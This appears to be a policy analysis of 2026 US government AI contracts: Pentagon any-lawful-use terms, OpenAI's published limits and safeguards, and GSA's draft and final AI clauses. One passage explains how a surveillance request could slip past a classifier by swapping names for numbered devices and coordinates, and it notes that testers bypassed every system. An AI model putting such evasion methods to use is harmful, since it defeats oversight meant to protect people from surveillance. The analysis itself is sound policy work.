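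Checking compliance with the terms looks more practical. A cleared monitor inside the classified network could read Claude Gov's risk scores, examine suspicious cases and tell both sides only whether someone had broken the agreement. It could also take the urgent calls about exceptions that Michael did not want to make to a company. This would need little new technology, because the system already records the scores. But the monitor would probably depend on the Pentagon for funding and access, and it could not force the department to stop violating the agreement.

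A public intermediary also could not have continued the relationship after 27 February, because Trump's order covered every agency. The government's central purchasing agency suspended Anthropic's models immediately. A private non-profit such as In-Q-Tel, which works for the Pentagon, would have had to give up either Anthropic or its military customer while Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with the company lasted.

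## Terms accepted by other AI developers and set by the central US purchasing agency

On 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth moved against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. By 1 May the Pentagon had such agreements with eight companies. All of them allow lawful use, but OpenAI's also contains specific limits on surveillance and weapons. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, proposed its own any-lawful-use clause in March and dropped it in June.

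### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI published extracts from its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The extracts first permit the Pentagon to use the model for "all lawful purposes", then set limits that mostly refer to existing law and policy.

OpenAI's contract says its model may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It cites the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senator Warren, a Democrat, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons (Warren, 2026). The clause therefore adds little to the Pentagon's own restrictions, whereas Anthropic wanted a ban that would apply regardless of Pentagon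 policy.

On surveillance, the first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, with the limits again set by existing law. Critics called this vague, and on 2 March the two sides added stronger wording, under which the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon also accepted that this prohibits deliberate tracking with personal data that it buys commercially, the kind of data Amodei had worried about.

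The new wording still leaves the government's lawyers some room for interpretation. It begins "Consistent with applicable laws", and it covers only intentional surveillance. If analysts follow a foreign group and collect messages from Americans who write to it, the Pentagon could argue that it did not intend to monitor those Americans.

OpenAI's Sam Altman also announced that the Pentagon had promised not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, use the company's services without a new agreement. This promise appears in OpenAI's description of the deal but not in the contract wording it published. The Intercept (2026) complained that the company's "muddled messaging" that week had only raised more questions.

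OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change could not loosen the limits. The extracts only partly support this. They give the date of the weapons directive, but they also refer to "applicable law", which ordinarily means whatever law is in force at the time. Other parts of the contract may settle this.

OpenAI relies at least as much on technical safeguards. It supplies the model only through the cloud, where it runs and updates what it calls a "safety stack", which includes classifiers. It doesn't supply a version without safeguards or install the model on devices in the field. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work on the project.

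Restricting the model to the cloud makes it harder to use in a fully autonomous weapon but does not rule that out. The company argues that such a weapon would need the model on board. This is true of a drone that has to keep fighting after it loses its radio link, but a weapon with a reliable connection could take instructions from a model in a data centre.

OpenAI's stronger argument is that it can check compliance itself. Unlike Anthropic, which cannot see how the Pentagon uses its model, OpenAI expects its own classifiers and staff to catch violations. If the Pentagon broke the contract, OpenAI could terminate it. But the published extracts include no clause giving OpenAI control over the safeguards, so outsiders can't tell who would prevail if a classifier blocked a use the Pentagon considered lawful. OpenAI may also face the same legal risk as Anthropic, because the D.C. Circuit later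 treated training a model to refuse tasks as a way of manipulating the model.

Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* recounts that many observers suspected OpenAI's safeguards were weaker, or even "completely toothless", because Hegseth had just refused to let Anthropic keep its bans. The weapons clause supports the suspicion that they are weaker. The revised surveillance clause is more substantial, and it is unclear why the Pentagon accepted it from OpenAI in March but could not settle with Anthropic. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic had failed to reach a deal. It opposed the designation and asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms.

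### Eight companies on classified networks

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced its wider set of agreements on 1 May. Its first press release named seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

The eight agreements give the Pentagon fewer than eight substitutes for Claude, because the companies don't all do the same job. Amazon and Oracle, for example, are important mainly for their cloud services, and Reflection had not yet publicly released a model when Warren wrote in July.

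The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the companies will supply their technology for "lawful operational use". This is the only term it discloses that matters for usage policies, and it mentions no exceptions or prices. Oracle (2026) used similar words in its announcement. The Pentagon also said it wanted to avoid "vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier.

Warren asked Hegseth for the full contracts by 20 July. She also asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether any had received narrower language than the Pentagon offered Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February. She cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to accept any lawful use. That strategy would make sense, because each good substitute for Claude reduces what the Pentagon loses by doing without it.

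| | Anthropic's position in February 2026 | OpenAI's published terms | Announced terms for all eight companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most uses, with two bans | All lawful purposes | Lawful operational use |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought data | Nothing specific |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent control where law or policy requires a human | Nothing specific |
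| Technical safeguards | Training before delivery; no view of use afterwards | Cloud only, with classifiers that OpenAI runs | Nothing specific |

The last column is a floor, because any of the companies may have negotiated private limits, as OpenAI did before it published them.

### A promise, a ban and a safeguard

The table mixes three kinds of restriction. A promise to obey current law adds almost nothing to the customer's existing duties, though it may let the vendor end the contract if the customer breaks the law. A contractual ban can forbid lawful uses, but someone has to notice a breach and act on it. A technical safeguard, such as a classifier or a model's trained refusals, works at the moment of use, regardless of whether lawyers have approved that use.

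Suppose a military intelligence unit buys location records for 50,000 phones in an American city and asks a model to list the owners who attended two protests outside a base. The unit's lawyers believe no law forbids this.

If the contract requires only that the unit obey the law, the unit can go ahead. Congress might ban the practice a year later, but the list would already exist. Under OpenAI's revised wording, the unit would break the contract because it is deliberately using bought data to track Americans. But the wording alone would not stop the model from producing the list, and the vendor might never find out.

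A classifier might block the request before the model answered, but it can assess only the text and data it receives. If the unit replaced the names with numbers and asked which devices appeared near two sets of coordinates, the request might look like ordinary data analysis.

| Request | Promise to obey current law | OpenAI's contractual ban | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| List protesters from bought phone records | Allows it, if the lawyers are right | Forbids it | Probably blocks it |
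| Run the same search with numbered devices | Allows it, if the lawyers are right | Forbids it | May miss it |
| Follow foreign agents whose contacts include Americans | Depends on surveillance law | Probably allows it, as the Americans are not the target | Could allow or block it |
| Find missing American soldiers through their phones | Probably allows it | Unclear, because this is also deliberate tracking | May block it by mistake |

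A ban and a classifier work better together than either does alone. The classifier gives the vendor some chance of discovering a breach, and the vendor can point to the ban in the contract to justify keeping the classifier when the customer complains. A determined user may still get past the classifier, as the UK AI Security Institute's testers did with every system they tried.

### GSA's cheap agreements and shared platform

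The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can use, so they don't each have to bargain alone. In August 2025 it announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic offered Claude for the same price. Google charged $0.47 per agency for a government version of Gemini through 2026, and in September xAI offered Grok for $0.42 for 18 months.

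These prices don't cover the cost of running the models. The companies presumably accepted the loss for a chance to win over federal staff before the offers ran out, much as software companies give students free licences.

GSA also opened USAi in August 2025, a platform where agencies can try models from several companies through one interface before they decide what to buy. This helps a department find out which model summarises its documents best, but the platform is less suited to testing for dangerous abilities.

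In March 2026, GSA and CAISI announced a joint effort to improve how agencies evaluate AI before buying it, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The partnership could strengthen CAISI considerably, because a developer with a poor result might lose sales across the government. But developers give CAISI early access voluntarily, and they might give less if they feared that a confidential test would affect their next contract. To avoid this, CAISI could keep its tests for buyers separate from its work on unreleased models.

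### The any-lawful-use clause that GSA dropped

On 6 March, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, GSA published a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract, and would have overridden any conflicting vendor policy.

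The draft went further than a licence by barring an AI system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but it said the vendor didn't have to retrain the model or alter its weights. A vendor could therefore have kept refusals trained into the model, although it would probably have had to remove a separate filter that enforced its usage policy. Much of OpenAI's protection in its Pentagon contract consists of such filters. The draft let an agency and a contractor agree on different licence terms for a particular order, though a small contractor might have struggled to get them.

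Law firms quickly noticed the effect on usage policies. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* (2026) described the draft as part of a wider push to influence AI design through contracts. Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to answer for its AI supplier's compliance with the whole clause, even though it had bought the model through a standard online agreement it could not negotiate.

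In June GSA removed both the any-lawful-use licence and the ban on refusals from its proposed clause, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The new draft limited the government's licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract. It also covered only features the vendor sells commercially, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. Under these terms, an agency that bought a model to answer questions about pensions would no longer be able to claim a right to use it for surveillance.

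Hegseth's January order still requires an any-lawful-use clause in the Pentagon's AI contracts, so the Pentagon and GSA, the government's two main buyers of AI, now take different positions. Their different needs may partly explain this. A pensions office seldom wants to do anything that a usage policy forbids, so GSA had little reason to drive away vendors over a right that most of its customers would never use.

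### The clause now in force

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. GSA used a "class deviation" to change its purchasing rules immediately and plans formal rulemaking later. The clause applies to new GSA solicitations, and officials may add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. GSA also planned to include it in a November update to its main catalogue of contracts for ordinary agency purchases, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

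| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Contracts for AI capabilities | When a language model processes government data | When a language model is a material part of the purchase and handles government data directly |
| Foreign AI | Forbidden | Contractors must use American models as far as possible | Contractors must use American models as far as possible |
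| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the government's principles | Contractors must ensure compliance | "Reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective |
| Conflicts with vendors' terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |

Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) compares the final clause with the June draft in detail and does not mention any return of the any-lawful-use licence. A vendor's usage policy therefore probably still applies where it doesn't conflict with the clause or with the work an agency has ordered. But if the order includes a use that the policy forbids, the order might override the policy. Vendors would do better to object before signing than to rely on their standard terms afterwards.

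The government's reasons for the clause go well beyond usage policies. The clause also sets duties that address problems an agency faces when it rents a model it cannot inspect. Contractors may not train their models on government data without permission and must keep it separate from other customers' data. They must report security incidents within 72 hours. They have seven days to tell the government if a change to a model makes its outputs noticeably more biased or weakens its safeguards, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

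The dispute over political neutrality arose from a July 2025 executive order that requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". Will (2026) reported in *'Hallelujah'* that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most of that language with "Hallelujah". She considered the requirement unworkable technically and as a contract term.

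The final clause still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but worried that officials could decide for themselves which content was "ideological". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause left less room for political pressure but still left some. Both concerns seem justified, because the contract doesn't define "ideological" content and a vendor therefore can't easily prove that its model is free of it.

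Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the June draft, and Nvidia argued that duties should depend on who handles government data rather than on who made the model. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but wanted more time to comply and clearer rules for models whose developers publish the weights. According to Mondaq, another major industry concern was that the draft overrode vendors' standard terms, although federal rules on commercial purchases aim to follow ordinary commercial practice.

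GSA answered several of these objections. Most of the duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data, although the main contractor has a stricter duty to vet them, using "best efforts" rather than just "due diligence". The agency also set a cap of 25% of the order's value on a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a system after a termination for cause. GSA said it wanted to reduce duplicated work, clarify the duties and make the clause more commercially workable. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, saw many improvements but warned that several remaining terms could keep companies out of the federal market.

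### Buying together at almost no cost

Central buying should increase the government's leverage. Suppose 40 agencies each pay a vendor $5 million a year, and dropping a ban in its usage policy would cost the vendor $50 million in other business. The vendor would refuse if a single agency demanded the change, but it would probably agree if GSA demanded it for all 40, because it would otherwise lose $200 million.

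At $1 per agency, the 40 agencies pay $40 in total. Threatening to withhold that sum is pointless, so GSA's leverage comes from the vendor's hope of later sales and the prestige of having the government as a customer. A company that has given up on those sales can end the arrangement at no cost, and even save the expense of running the service.

Agencies may also become dependent on their current vendor. Suppose an agency with 20,000 staff has used a model for a year at the introductory price. A rival would charge $250 a person, or $5 million a year, and switching would cost another $4 million for retraining and new software. If the agency looks only one year ahead, it would pay its current vendor up to $9 million, or $450 a person. If it plans over three years, the rival would cost $19 million in total, so the current vendor could charge up to about $317 a person each year.

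The agency's dependence on a vendor would also weaken its position in negotiating permitted uses. A vendor that could charge $67 more per person than its rival could instead match the rival's price and refuse to relax its usage policy.

GSA has taken some sensible precautions. It signed agreements with several competing vendors, and USAi lets agencies compare them. The new clause also requires contractors to let agencies export agency data in standard formats and forbids them to obstruct a move to another service, according to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). If these requirements halved the cost of switching in the example, the most the current vendor could charge over three years would fall from $317 to about $283 a person.

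Central buying also lets the government drop a vendor everywhere at once. When GSA dropped Anthropic in February, agencies that had relied on its GSA contract had to find a replacement even if they had no complaint about Claude. The threat of such a cut-off may worry vendors, but even with a standard export format, agencies would still have to retrain staff and test their software with a different model.
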